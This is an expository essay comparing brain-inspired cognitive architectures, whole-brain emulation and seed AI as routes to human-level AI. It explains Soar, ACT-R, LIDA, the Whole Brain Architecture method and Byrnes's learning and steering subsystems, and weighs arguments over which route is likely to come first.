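# Brain-inspired cognitive architectures, whole-brain emulation and seed AI as routes to human-level AI

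## Three routes to human-level AI and how to tell them apart

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost everything a capable human can do by thinking. Researchers and philosophers have proposed several ways to build it. With a brain-inspired architecture, engineers would build a system of cooperating parts organised the way the brain is. With whole-brain emulation, they would scan one person's brain and reproduce it in software. With seed AI, they would write a more modest program that improves its own design until it reaches the human level. These routes require different kinds of science, and people would have different reasons to trust or fear the resulting minds.

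Older sources use the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-equivalent AI, and define them slightly differently. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a definition taken from a survey of AI researchers. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, asked for a system at least as smart as humans in most or all facets of intelligence. Bostrom's definition includes some physical work, since nursing and plumbing are professions, while Eth's covers only mental abilities. Neither requires consciousness. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft*, an early typology of digital minds, states explicitly that a machine need not be sentient to count, so long as it can achieve goals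 in a wide variety of environments about as well as people can.

A cognitive architecture is the fixed organisation of a mind or program, made up of its memories, its learning processes, its way of deciding what to do, and the channels that pass information between them. The architecture stays the same when the system's knowledge changes. Someone who learns Portuguese, for example, gains a vocabulary and a grammar but keeps the same kinds of memory and ways of learning. A module is a part of an architecture with its own job and a defined interface to the other parts. A program's long-term memory can be a module. Other parts send it a query and get back the closest stored records, and a programmer could rewrite its internal code without changing anything else.

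A system made of modules can still be hard to understand. The *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* contrasts a "transparent" AI, whose programmers wrote the code explicitly and largely understand it, with an "opaque" one, which might be a messy ensemble of cognitive modules, like the human brain. Different teams might have written those modules for different purposes and in different programming languages.

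### What the two brain-based routes copy

Any information-processing system can be described by what it computes, what algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry out the algorithm, a distinction cognitive scientists usually credit to the vision researcher David Marr. An electronic calculator and a schoolchild with a pencil both get 1,081 when they multiply 23 by 47, so they compute the same thing. Their algorithms differ, because the child does long multiplication in decimal and the calculator shifts and adds binary numbers. If the child learned the calculator's binary procedure and worked through it on paper, the two would use the same algorithm but still have no physical parts in common.

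A brain-inspired architecture copies the brain's algorithms, or the way the brain organises them. Its designers study how brains learn, remember and choose, then write software that works the same way, leaving out biological detail they judge irrelevant. Bostrom lists some principles that are already known, including that the brain is a neural network, learns through reinforcement (reward and punishment) and processes perceptions in a hierarchy. He suggests that perhaps only a few more basic principles remain to be found. Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* describes a more specific model, in which the brain combines large-scale learning algorithms, in the cortex and elsewhere, with specific evolved reflexes in structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. An AI built on this model would have a powerful general learner and a separate set of built-in responses, but would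 not contain any person's memories.

Sources differ on how much of the brain designers must copy. For Eth, "certain key features" of its architecture are enough. *Neuromorphic AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk has taken place, requires most of the functionality to come from the human brain. The difference matters because an AI that borrows only a few key insights about brains might be very unlike a human, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

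Whole-brain emulation copies a particular brain into software, part by part. In Bostrom's description, technicians freeze a brain or vitrify it (turn it into a glass-like solid), cut it into thin slices and feed the slices through an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software extracts a three-dimensional map of the connections between neurons. Programmers then combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves and run the result on a powerful enough computer. The emulation reproduces how the parts affect one another, so a simulated neuron fires when the original would have. If the emulation is accurate enough, Bostrom writes, the digital mind would keep the beliefs, desires and personality of the person scanned.

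People who faithfully reproduced a brain's parts would reproduce its algorithms too, without having to work them out, just as a scribe can copy a Greek manuscript letter by letter without reading Greek. This is why Bostrom expects emulation to need very sophisticated technology but no new deep theoretical breakthrough. Eth likewise says that the brain-inspired route needs a more conceptual understanding of neuroscience, and emulation a more detailed one. Emulation presumably also needs more computing power, because it has to simulate a great deal that a brain-inspired design can leave out.

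### Seed AI and de novo AI

A seed AI is an initial AI system that can improve its own design, and thereby its ability to make further improvements. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. For example, developers might take a program that is good at finding better algorithms for other programs and apply it to its own search procedure. If the program finds a better procedure and installs it, the new version can then find possible changes that the old version would have missed. This loop, in which each gain in ability helps to produce the next, is called recursive self-improvement.

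Much software that gets better with use falls outside the definition. A chess program that practises against itself revises its estimates of positions but doesn't change its learning rule. An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, can produce a faster version of itself when run on its own code. But the new compiler applies the same optimisations as the old one, so a second round gains nothing. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys several types of self-improving software, and the term "self-improving" alone does little to identify which type someone means.

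Definitions of seed AI also differ in what the system must be able to change. The LessWrong entry requires it to rewrite its own source code without human intervention, while *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* requires only that a modest AI improve its own architecture. The broader definition suits modern machine learning better, because most of a neural network's abilities are stored in numerical weights set by training rather than in code that a programmer could read.

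None of these definitions refers to the brain. "Seed AI" describes how a system grows, while "brain-inspired architecture" and "whole-brain emulation" describe where its design came from, so a system can belong to two categories at once. Eth notes in passing that an emulation could iteratively improve its own code, though he expects the brain's messy architecture to slow it down. A brain-inspired system could also do this if it had access to its own design and enough programming skill.

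The category that properly stands beside the two brain-based ones is de novo AI, which means AI designed from engineering principles without copying the brain. Eth's 2017 paper divides human-level AI into de novo AGI, "neuromorphic" AGI (his name for the brain-inspired kind) and whole-brain emulation. All three answer the question of what the builders used as their model. Combining that question with the question of who does the improving gives six possibilities:

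| What the builders used as a model | People improve the system | The system improves itself |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's organisation or algorithms | Researchers revise a brain-like learner as neuroscience advances | A brain-like learner redesigns its own learning rule |
| One particular brain | Technicians correct the scan and the neuron models | An emulated programmer edits the software that runs her |
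| Engineering principles (de novo) | Developers release a better version | A program rewrites its own algorithms |

Writers who discuss seed AI have usually had the bottom right-hand cell in mind. Bostrom mentions seed AI while describing a "top-down" mathematical path that makes little or no use of biology. The LessWrong entry gives as its rigorous specification the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. This association explains why seed AI, which is a way for a system to grow, is listed alongside two kinds of design, but the definition of seed AI doesn't require a design of that kind.

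De novo AI is a wide category. At one end is AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent which, as Bostrom notes, would take a physically impossible amount of computing power to run. At the other end is everyday machine learning, and Eth observes that safety researchers often think of de novo AGI as an extension of it. Eth also includes genetic algorithms, which breed programs through variation and selection. They count as de novo because they imitate the process that produced brains without copying any brain, but they can still produce a working program that its makers do not understand.

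Eth also sorts the categories by their inputs. All of them need computing hardware. De novo AI adds AI research, and he considers these two inputs sufficient if both are advanced enough. The brain-inspired route adds neuroscience. Emulation also adds neuroscience and, in his view, will probably need nanoscale probes to record activity inside a living brain, though other researchers dispute that requirement. The inputs also support one another, since better AI helps neuroscientists analyse their data and better hardware helps everybody. Eth calls the division into three a simplification.

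Bostrom's 2014 book listed three further paths to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. They are biological enhancement of human cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations of people. All three start from living humans instead of building a new mind, so they fall outside the comparison.

### Borderline cases

Suppose a laboratory simulates a generic human brain, with realistic neurons wired in a way typical of the species rather than copied from one individual. Eth places such a system somewhere between neuromorphic AGI and emulation. It copies the brain's working parts, as an emulation does, but like a brain-inspired architecture it is not a copy of any particular person. This makes a large practical difference, because what an adult knows and cares about depends on the details of that adult's wiring. A generic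 brain would presumably have to learn most of this from the start, as a child does, and its builders could not predict its character from that of a known person.

A real emulation project might produce something of this sort by accident. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* allows for low-fidelity copies that are humanlike without being copies of anyone, and for others that can do some human tasks but are otherwise alien. Bostrom thinks a cruder technique that yields a "distorted human-ish mind" would probably arrive before a faithful one. Emulation is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful test is whether the software behaves as the scanned brain would have.

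Ordinary neural networks are harder to place because their ancestry is partly biological. Arslan (2025), in *Artificial Human Intelligence*, traces the convolutional network, long the standard design for recognising images, to the hierarchical structure of the cortex. He reserves the label "human-inspired" for systems whose core architecture, built-in assumptions or learning rules derive from human cognition or neurobiology, a test that convolutional networks pass in part. But he also says the field has since moved towards larger models, more data and fewer built-in assumptions, and he cites evidence that as networks become more accurate, the visual features they use become less like those people rely on. A network can also resemble the brain without being modelled on it. Engineers designed residual networks, in which signals can skip over layers, for efficiency, and researchers later found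 physiological parallels.

The term "brain-inspired" is more useful when it applies only to systems whose overall organisation or main learning algorithms come from the brain. If one borrowed component were enough, nearly every current AI system would qualify, and the term would not distinguish one approach from another. Under the narrower definition, an ordinary neural network is de novo AI, even though neural networks were originally inspired by biology.

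The word "neuromorphic" causes a different confusion, because computer engineers use it for brain-like hardware. Rager and Webster, in a 2022 post on the safety of such hardware, credit its brain-like features with lower energy consumption, faster operation and smaller size, and Science News' *More brainlike computers could change AI for the better* calls the field "neuromorphic computing". A brain-like chip running an ordinary program is not a brain-inspired architecture, because only the hardware resembles a brain. Conversely, Byrnes's general learner with its built-in responses would still be brain-inspired on ordinary processors. Brain-like hardware and algorithms can occur together, since some chips suit programs that communicate in spikes, as neurons do, and adjust each connection using only local information. Arslan counts both features as human-inspired, and a program that learned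 this way would have copied part of the brain's algorithm whatever machine it ran on.

The older safety literature uses "neuromorphic AI" for the design of the software. Bostrom defines it as AI that takes elements from biology but is not fully biologically realistic, and Eth lists computing hardware as a separate input. The usage predates both of them. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, an online discussion of a workshop that followed the 2011 Singularity Summit, participants treat emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI as alternatives, and one explains that designers can draw inspiration from the brain's example of how to put neurons together. Even specialists mix this sense with the hardware one, a problem that the term "brain-inspired" avoids. For example, LessWrong files Rager and Webster's post about hardware under its entry for neuromorphic AI, which defines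 the term by functionality copied from the brain.

A language model such as those behind current chatbots learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. It takes a great deal from humans, but mainly the products of their thinking. In Marr's terms, it approximates part of what people compute without copying their algorithm or their neurons. Arslan's taxonomy likewise classes systems that depend on human feedback for their training as human-assisted rather than human-inspired. He does argue that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek draw indirect inspiration from the brain's division into specialised modules, but indirect inspiration for one feature is weak grounds for reclassifying the whole system. Training might still have led a model to methods that resemble the brain's. Researchers can look for such parallels, but any they found would have come from training and not from designers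 copying the brain.

A language model on its own is therefore de novo AI by origin. Whether it is also a seed AI depends on whether it improves its own design, not on its origin. Developers now also run language models in a loop with tools and memory. The resulting agents have their own organisation, which researchers can compare with the brain's.

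## How a brain-inspired cognitive architecture works

Engineers who want to copy the brain's organisation must first choose which description of it to copy. Some start from psychology and reproduce the memories and decision steps that explain how people behave. Others start from a theory of attention, a wiring diagram of the brain, or a theory of how the brain learns. This choice determines the program's parts and what passes between them.

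### Soar, ACT-R and the standard model of the mind

John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began work on Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s, aiming to build one program that could work on any kind of problem. Soar holds its description of the current situation in a working memory and its skills in a procedural memory, which consists of if-then rules. In each cycle, new perceptions enter working memory, and every rule whose conditions match them fires at the same time. Some of these rules propose actions, called operators, and others add preferences among the proposals. A fixed decision procedure compares the preferences and selects one operator. Further rules then carry it out by changing working memory or sending a command to the motor system.

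Suppose a woman has a free hour after work and could spend it at the gym or at a café. In a Soar model of her decision, one rule proposes the gym because working memory records that she has a free hour and a packed gym bag. Another proposes the café because working memory contains a message from a friend. If a third rule ranks the gym higher on days when she hasn't exercised, the decision procedure selects the gym. If no rule ranks the two options, Soar reaches an impasse and opens a subproblem to break the tie. In the subproblem, it can retrieve what happened the last time she skipped the gym, or use other rules to simulate each option. Once this produces a preference, a learning process called chunking turns it into a new rule, which supplies the preference immediately the next time the situation arises.

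The psychologist John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built ACT-R to model human behaviour in detail, including reaction times and errors. ACT-R has separate modules for vision, hand movement, current goals and factual memory. The modules work in parallel, but each exposes only a buffer that holds one item at a time. A central set of rules can use only the contents of these buffers. About every 50 milliseconds, ACT-R selects one matching rule, favouring those that have worked well before, and the rule changes a buffer or sends a request to a module. These limits help explain why people find it hard to do two demanding things at once.

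Much of ACT-R's precision comes from numbers attached to its symbols. Each fact in memory has an activation, which determines how likely the system is to retrieve it and how quickly. The basic part of the activation is ln(Σ t^−0.5), where each t is the time in seconds since one past use of the fact. If the woman has thought about the café's closing time only once, 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and the activation is about −2.3. If she also thought about it 4 seconds ago, the sum rises to 0.6 and the activation to about −0.5. Frequent and recent use therefore makes a fact easier to recall, as it does in people. Anderson's group also assigned the modules to brain regions and compared the model's predicted activity with brain scans of people doing the same tasks.

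In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom published *A Standard Model of the Mind*, which set out what they took to be common ground among Soar, ACT-R and Rosenbloom's later architecture, Sigma. Their model has five parts: perception, motor control, working memory, a long-term memory for facts and a long-term memory for skills. Working memory connects the other four. The skill memory selects one action per cycle, and a cycle lasts about 50 milliseconds in humans. Complex activities such as planning arise from long sequences of cycles, not from separate modules. The model omits emotion, mental imagery and other topics on which the three researchers saw no consensus.

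Architectures such as Soar and ACT-R model the mind more than the brain. Soar in particular would count only weakly as brain-inspired in the narrower sense. Yamakawa (2021), in *The whole brain architecture approach*, places Soar and ACT-R in a tradition that began with symbolic AI, and objects that this tradition leaves researchers with a large design burden. The architecture supplies the cycle and the memories, but people must still write many of the initial rules by hand.

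### LIDA and the global workspace

Stan Franklin and his colleagues at the University of Memphis built LIDA around the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. Baars proposed that the brain contains many specialised processes that run unconsciously and in parallel. At any moment one piece of content wins a competition for attention, and the brain broadcasts it to all the other processes. On this theory, the broadcast makes the content conscious.

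LIDA implements the theory as a cycle that repeats several times a second. Suppose the woman is reading in the café when a smoke alarm goes off. Perceptual memory identifies the sound, and the result enters a workspace where LIDA builds a model of the current situation. Related memories also enter the workspace, perhaps of an alarm set off by burnt toast. Small programs called attention codelets each search for one kind of content, such as danger or a friend's voice, and group what they find into coalitions. The coalitions compete, and LIDA broadcasts the contents of the one with the highest activation to every module. Procedural memory then supplies possible actions, and an action-selection module chooses one, such as looking towards the kitchen. The broadcast also triggers learning, which updates the memory modules with the broadcast content.

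LIDA differs from ACT-R mainly in how information reaches the rest of the system. An ACT-R rule responds to whatever is in the buffers, and the module that receives its request doesn't need information about what the other modules are doing. In LIDA, information must first win the competition, and then every module receives it. Designers can therefore add a module without specifying in advance which others should send it messages. They still have to decide what makes a coalition strong, and a poor choice would leave the system attending to the wrong things.

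### The Whole Brain Architecture method

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese organisation, has promoted this approach since 2015. Hiroshi Yamakawa and the Initiative assume that engineers can reproduce the brain's functions by building a machine-learning component for each part of the brain and connecting the components as the brain does. Components can be combined in an enormous number of ways, and Yamakawa argues that the brain's wiring can narrow the search. Few people understand both neuroscience and software engineering well enough to do all the work, so the Initiative has people who know neuroscience draw a reference diagram and programmers build software to match it.

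The reference diagram has two layers. The first maps anatomical circuits and the connections between them. Its smallest unit is a "uniform circuit", a group of mostly similar neurons in one brain region. Yamakawa considers larger units, such as the whole hippocampus, too coarse to reproduce what the brain does, and thinks modeling details inside each neuron would make the software needlessly complicated and slow. The second layer is a software diagram that gives each circuit a hypothetical function and each connection a meaning.

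Yamakawa illustrates this with the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that help select actions. In the anatomical layer, neurons in one part of the striatum connect to other circuits, and a region called the substantia nigra pars compacta releases dopamine. In the software layer, the striatal neurons become a component that calculates the value of actions, the dopamine region becomes one that calculates prediction errors, and the dopamine becomes the error signal. A programmer can implement these components without knowing the anatomy.

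Neuroscientists know the function of only a few circuits this well. To fill in the rest, Yamakawa proposes the Structure-constrained Interface Decomposition method, or SCID, which has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a brain region and decide what it does as a whole. In parallel, they record its anatomy in the map and check that at least one software design could turn its inputs into its outputs.
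2. They break the overall function into smaller functions in as many ways as they can think of, matching each smaller function to a circuit and each exchange of data to a real connection.
3. They reject the candidates that conflict with findings from neuroscience, psychology, evolution or development, and write the functions from the surviving candidates into the map.

Researchers have traditionally worked out what a circuit does by looking for neurons whose activity tracks something recognisable, such as the animal's location. This works near the senses and muscles, but activity in much of the brain mixes many kinds of information. SCID needs only the circuit's wiring and a plausible overall function, so researchers can apply it almost anywhere in the brain. They first used it to identify which part of the entorhinal cortex keeps track of an animal's position as it moves, and then to interpret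 the signals that pass between regions of the neocortex.

SCID's weakness is that wiring rarely determines function, so its hypotheses about function still have to be tested. Several software designs could fit the same connections, and Yamakawa acknowledges that a diagram that survives the third step may still be wrong about the brain. The database also accepts rival hypotheses when the evidence can't rule either out. Its anatomical data is mostly human for the neocortex, but comes from monkeys and rodents for many other regions.

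Programmers who build from the diagram first write simple rules by hand to stand in for each component, then replace them with learning components one at a time. Machine-learning components often behave in ways their designers didn't expect, and faults are much harder to trace when several components are learning at once. The Initiative also plans to merge programs that different teams wrote for different tasks. If two programs each contain a component for the same hippocampal circuit, the teams can use the shared map to see which parts to combine. Yamakawa suggests checking that the software still resembles the brain by comparing its structure and activity with those of real circuits. Researchers could also disable one component and see whether the program fails in the same way as a patient with damage to the corresponding brain region.

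### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), he assigns more than 90% of the brain's volume to the learning subsystem, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. He proposes that these parts produce useless signals at first and become useful only by learning during the animal's life. The steering subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and many of its circuits work from birth. A mouse's brainstem, for example, has a detector for approaching birds that connects directly to a circuit for running away.

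In the sixth post, *Big picture of motivation*, Byrnes describes how the two subsystems make decisions together. The cortex learns a model of the world by predicting the next sensory input. It also uses the model to propose plans, or "thoughts", such as going to the gym. Byrnes treats the model and the planner as one part, which he calls the Thought Generator.

A set of learned critics, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, then evaluates the plan. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the one for a sweet taste or for goosebumps. One critic predicts valence, the brain's overall estimate of whether a thought is good or bad. Together, the predictions form a scorecard, which lets innate circuits respond to thoughts about things evolution could not anticipate. Genes cannot specify which neurons will come to represent a café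 that opened last year, but they can build a circuit that responds to a predicted sweet taste, whatever thought produced the prediction.

The innate circuits combine the scorecard with their own information about pain, hunger and other bodily states to produce the actual valence. If the valence is strongly positive, the plan persists and can start to control the muscles. If it is strongly negative, the cortex drops the plan and produces another. The innate circuits often use the critic's prediction, but they can also override it. In an experiment Byrnes cites, animals had learned to associate a cue with an unpleasantly salty taste. When the animals later became short of salt, the critic still predicted something bad, but the innate circuits had both a prediction of salt and a signal that the body needed it. The circuits could therefore make the cue attractive before the animals had ever enjoyed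 the taste.

An override also teaches the critic. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in AI, gives a simple version of the correction:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate of how good the current situation is, and V(s′) is its estimate for the next one. The reward received on the way is r, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.4 when the woman sets out for the café. The smell of fresh bread gives her a small reward of 0.1, and when she sees a free table the estimate rises to 0.7. If γ is 0.9, then δ = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.33. The error is positive because things went better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for setting out. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the new estimate is 0.433. If the same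 events kept recurring, the estimate would approach 0.73, where the error is zero.

Byrnes thinks the brain uses a somewhat different rule, in which the critic learns to predict the next value set by the innate circuits, whenever that comes, rather than the textbook sum of future rewards. While the circuits don't override the critic's estimates, each new estimate serves as the correct answer for the previous one, so with the same two estimates and no discount the error would be 0.3. He points out that forty seconds of pain from a stubbed toe don't seem twice as bad afterwards as twenty, as they should if the brain added up the pain over time. Byrnes also notes that reward in textbooks usually depends on the situation and the action, whereas in the brain it also depends on what the animal is thinking. He therefore uses "model-based reinforcement learning" loosely, for any system that learns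 from reward and plans with a model.

### What counts as a module in Soar and in Byrnes's design

Byrnes's own example, the choice between the gym and the café, works differently in his design than in Soar. The woman first thinks of going to the gym. Her critics predict effort, and perhaps also pride, and the innate circuits give the thought a mildly positive valence. Then she thinks of the café. The critics predict something sweet and a friend's company, and if she is hungry, the innate circuits may give this thought a higher valence. If they do, the thought persists and she sets off for the café. If they give it a lower valence, it fades and the thought of the gym returns.

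Soar can hold two proposals in working memory and compare them directly. Byrnes argues that the brain can't do this with complete plans, because each plan is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex and both would need the same neurons. He cites recordings from rats at a fork in a maze, whose brain activity represented first one path and then the other. He accepts that some comparison happens in parallel, as small groups of neurons compete to shape the next thought.

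The two designs are also modular in different ways. Soar's modules divide the work of thinking. Its procedural memory stores rules about gyms next to rules about tax returns, and a programmer can find the rule that favoured exercise, read it and delete it. The main boundary in Byrnes's design separates what evolution supplied from what the animal learned, and the scorecard is the interface between them. Knowledge of cafés is spread through a learned model that no programmer wrote, so an engineer could replace the innate circuits more easily than edit one belief. The cortex cannot sustain a thought that the innate circuits reject, and the innate circuits lack the knowledge of the world needed to plan, so Byrnes does not regard the two subsystems as rival agents, one rational and the other impulsive.

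Byrnes presents all this as his own view, not a consensus among neuroscientists, and some readers reject the role he gives to planning. In another post, he explains how someone who once enjoyed prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake, might plan to order another. *Social agency*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this and attributes the order to an association between food and ordering that Byrnes learned from other people. Both explanations predict the same behaviour for a familiar errand, so a better test would be a goal that someone can reach only by a method that neither they nor anyone they know has tried. A learned association would offer little guidance there.

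### Innate modules or learning from scratch

Psychologists also use "module" in a narrower sense, for a mental mechanism that evolution specialised for one kind of problem. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind contains many of these, including one for detecting people who break social agreements. Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle in which participants choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule has been broken. Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most do when breaking the rule means taking a benefit without meeting its conditions, even if the rule is unfamiliar and the logic is the same.

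In *The Blank Slate*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that genes organise the cortex in detail before experience can shape it. He cites mice in which researchers had disabled a gene that neurons need to release their chemical signals. The mice still formed normal brain layers and connections before birth, although almost no signals could pass between their neurons. He also describes a boy who suffered damage to visual parts of his brain at one day old. At sixteen he still could not recognise faces, so the rest of his cortex had not learned to do the job.

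Jacob Cannell took the opposite position in a 2015 essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. He argued that most of the brain's specialised abilities come from general learning algorithms trained on different data. Experiments on newborn ferrets support this. Researchers redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing, and it developed neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. The ferrets could see with the rewired region, though less sharply than usual. This suggests that a region's input largely determines what it learns to do, but that one region is not a perfect substitute for another.

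Byrnes also cites newborns as evidence that the cortex learns from scratch. If the cortex has to learn everything, any useful behaviour present at birth must come from elsewhere, mainly the brainstem. He quotes a 1991 review by Morton and Johnson which concluded that this was mostly true of newborns' perception and movement. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly relies on the same review to defend the same view. Blumberg and Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex gains control of the eyes, head and limbs only gradually, during the first year and after. But this evidence is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate adults who stick out their tongues. By three months a baby has also been awake for about four million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn, and some learning may occur in the womb.

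The structure of the cortex provides another argument that it learns its abilities. Adults use the cortex for vision, language, movement and planning, yet its regions look broadly similar, and there is a gradual transition between the simpler three-layered cortex and the six-layered cortex. Byrnes infers that all the regions run variations of one algorithm. If so, they must acquire their different abilities by learning, just as engineers can train the same type of neural network to produce text or control a robot. The argument depends on the cortex being fairly uniform, and Byrnes acknowledges that neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

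He bases a more specific argument on granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a great many combinations. The cerebellum has about 50 billion of them, more than half the neurons in the brain. Byrnes doubts that the human genome, which contains less than a gigabyte of information, could specify every connection. Genetically identical fruit flies have different connections in a structure that probably does the same job. If the mixing is partly random, later neurons can use it only by learning which combinations are informative. This is good evidence for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, because only some areas of the cortex have granule cells.

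Some of the evidence on each side is compatible with the other view. Byrnes's theory includes an innate learning algorithm and an innate large-scale wiring plan, so he can accept Pinker's result with the mice. He can also explain some specialised abilities through the steering subsystem. Newborns' brainstems appear to direct their attention to faces, which would give the cortex a lot of practice at recognising them. The card experiments show that adults reason better about cheating, but they do not show whether evolution built that skill into the cortex or gave people an interest in cheating that led them to learn it. The boy who could not recognise faces is harder for Byrnes to explain. He could reply that face recognition needs a particular set of connections that only some regions have, but this would make regions of the cortex less interchangeable than the simplest version of his view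 suggests. The two sides still disagree about whether any part of the cortex contains useful, specific knowledge before it has learned anything.

### How much builders would have to copy

If Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker are right, a faithful brain-inspired architecture needs many specialised mechanisms. Its builders would have to learn how each one works or find another way to produce the same ability. Knowing how people detect cheats would tell them little about how people recognise faces or learn grammar.

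If Byrnes is right, builders need the learning algorithms, the large-scale wiring between the parts that use them, and settings such as how fast each part learns. The system would learn the rest. Byrnes compares this with an artificial neural network, whose training rule is far simpler than the trained network. He also expects that builders could omit some parts of the brain, since some people live independently and hold down jobs without a cerebellum.

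Under Byrnes's definition, a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms would still learn from scratch, and builders of a brain-inspired AI might need to copy all of them. He thinks the real number is much smaller, partly because people can learn quantum mechanics, which resembles nothing in their evolutionary past. He argues that an algorithm that can do this must rely on simple and very general patterns. He accepts that the wiring could be complicated, and cites a study that distinguished 180 areas of the human cortex, but builders could take that information from published maps.

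Builders would also need some of the steering subsystem. Byrnes suggests that an early learner probably needs a curiosity drive, and perhaps one that draws its attention to human speech and activity. It wouldn't need hunger or a fear of spiders. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, his summary of the 2026 changes, he adds that if bodies or hormones turn out to matter for intelligence, programmers can simulate them. He doesn't think human social instincts are necessary either, since people whose social instincts differ greatly from the norm can still be highly intelligent. Whether builders should include them anyway is an alignment question.

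The list could be longer if evolution shaped learning in more detail. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, which endorses Byrnes's division of the brain, describes an earlier proposal that evolution gave the brain many highly specific cost functions, or measures of error that learning tries to reduce. Different cost functions might train different parts of the cortex to learn what the animal needs. The cortex could then start with no specific knowledge but still depend on many innate training signals. A system that copied only the learning algorithm and a general drive towards curiosity could learn, but it might not learn the things that make people capable.

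## The argument that brain-inspired architectures will come first

Some writers expect the first human-level AI to be a brain-inspired architecture. Byrnes discussed why this might be the most plausible route on the Future of Life Institute podcast, in *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, and Bostrom thinks such a system would probably arrive before an emulation. The case rests on five premises, which different authors have defended separately. A brain-inspired architecture has two rivals, whole-brain emulation and de novo AI, and a premise may favour it over only one of them. Seed AI is not a third rival, because a system of any design might improve itself.

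### 1. The brain shows that its organisation is enough

The human brain already produces human-level intelligence, so engineers who copied everything relevant about its organisation would know in advance that the design could work. A team with an original design would not know this, and might spend decades on a method that stops improving well short of the human level.

The human brain shows that intelligence is possible, but not that it is easy to build. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes a warning from Bostrom's book that the existence of human beings doesn't make intelligence a likely product of evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asks how likely it is lives on one of those planets, and they would see the same thing if it evolved almost everywhere. Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases.

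Copying the brain avoids most of this difficulty, because engineers can inspect a design that evolution had to find. The rarity of that discovery is little evidence of how hard the design is to copy.

The premise is certain for the brain as a whole but only probable for its organisation. The working example is a whole brain, including its cells and chemistry, after years of experience in a body. If intelligence depends on something inside the cells, software that copies only the wiring and the learning rules might fail. Cochlear implants give some grounds for optimism, because they let many deaf people understand speech by stimulating the auditory nerve, although they contain nothing like the hair cells they replace. But a sensor is much easier to replace than a piece of cortex.

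### 2. Copying the algorithms takes less knowledge than copying the cells

Engineers can train a neural network to recognise cats without knowing how the finished network does it. Byrnes thinks the builders of a brain-inspired AI could similarly copy how the brain learns without understanding most of its biology. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he gives the example of the stomatogastric ganglion, a circuit of about thirty neurons in crustaceans. Neuroscientists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades with electrodes and computer models. They still can't fully explain how it works, according to *The Idea of the Brain*, a book Byrnes quotes, though he says he hasn't checked its references. The circuit only produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do with one line of Python.

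Evolved mechanisms are often untidy because evolution keeps whatever happens to work. Byrnes cites a 1996 experiment by Adrian Thompson, who used an evolutionary algorithm to configure 37 logic gates on a chip. The resulting circuit performed a task that looked impossible with so few parts. It behaved differently on nominally identical chips, and it seems to have used stray electrical effects between components. Neurons have many more side effects of this kind that evolution can use.

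Byrnes concludes that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and write ordinary code that does the same. Animals survive by exploiting regularities in their surroundings, so he expects those regularities to explain every useful operation. He is most confident about the cortex, which he thinks predicts the world and chooses actions, and much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem. An instinct there might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, and so have no neat explanation.

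He even expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. Researchers know which human abilities they want to reproduce, such as conversation and invention. A full account of the worm would have to cover every quirk that helps it survive, including some that matter only once in several generations.

In *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson bets that emulation will come first instead. An emulation needs software substitutes for brain cells, which take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Every other route needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does. Emulation also needs scans and computing power, but if cells are simple to model, the scans can be less detailed and the computers smaller. Hanson therefore thinks the outcome depends mainly on whether the best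 substitute for a brain cell is simpler than the best substitute for a whole brain.

Researchers have emulated some parts of the brain that process the first signals from the eyes and ears. The cells there seem to do fairly simple jobs, as most cells in other organs do. Hanson argues that he would be wrong only if people found a design for intelligence far simpler than evolution's, yet failed in almost every attempt to simplify the cells that evolution used.

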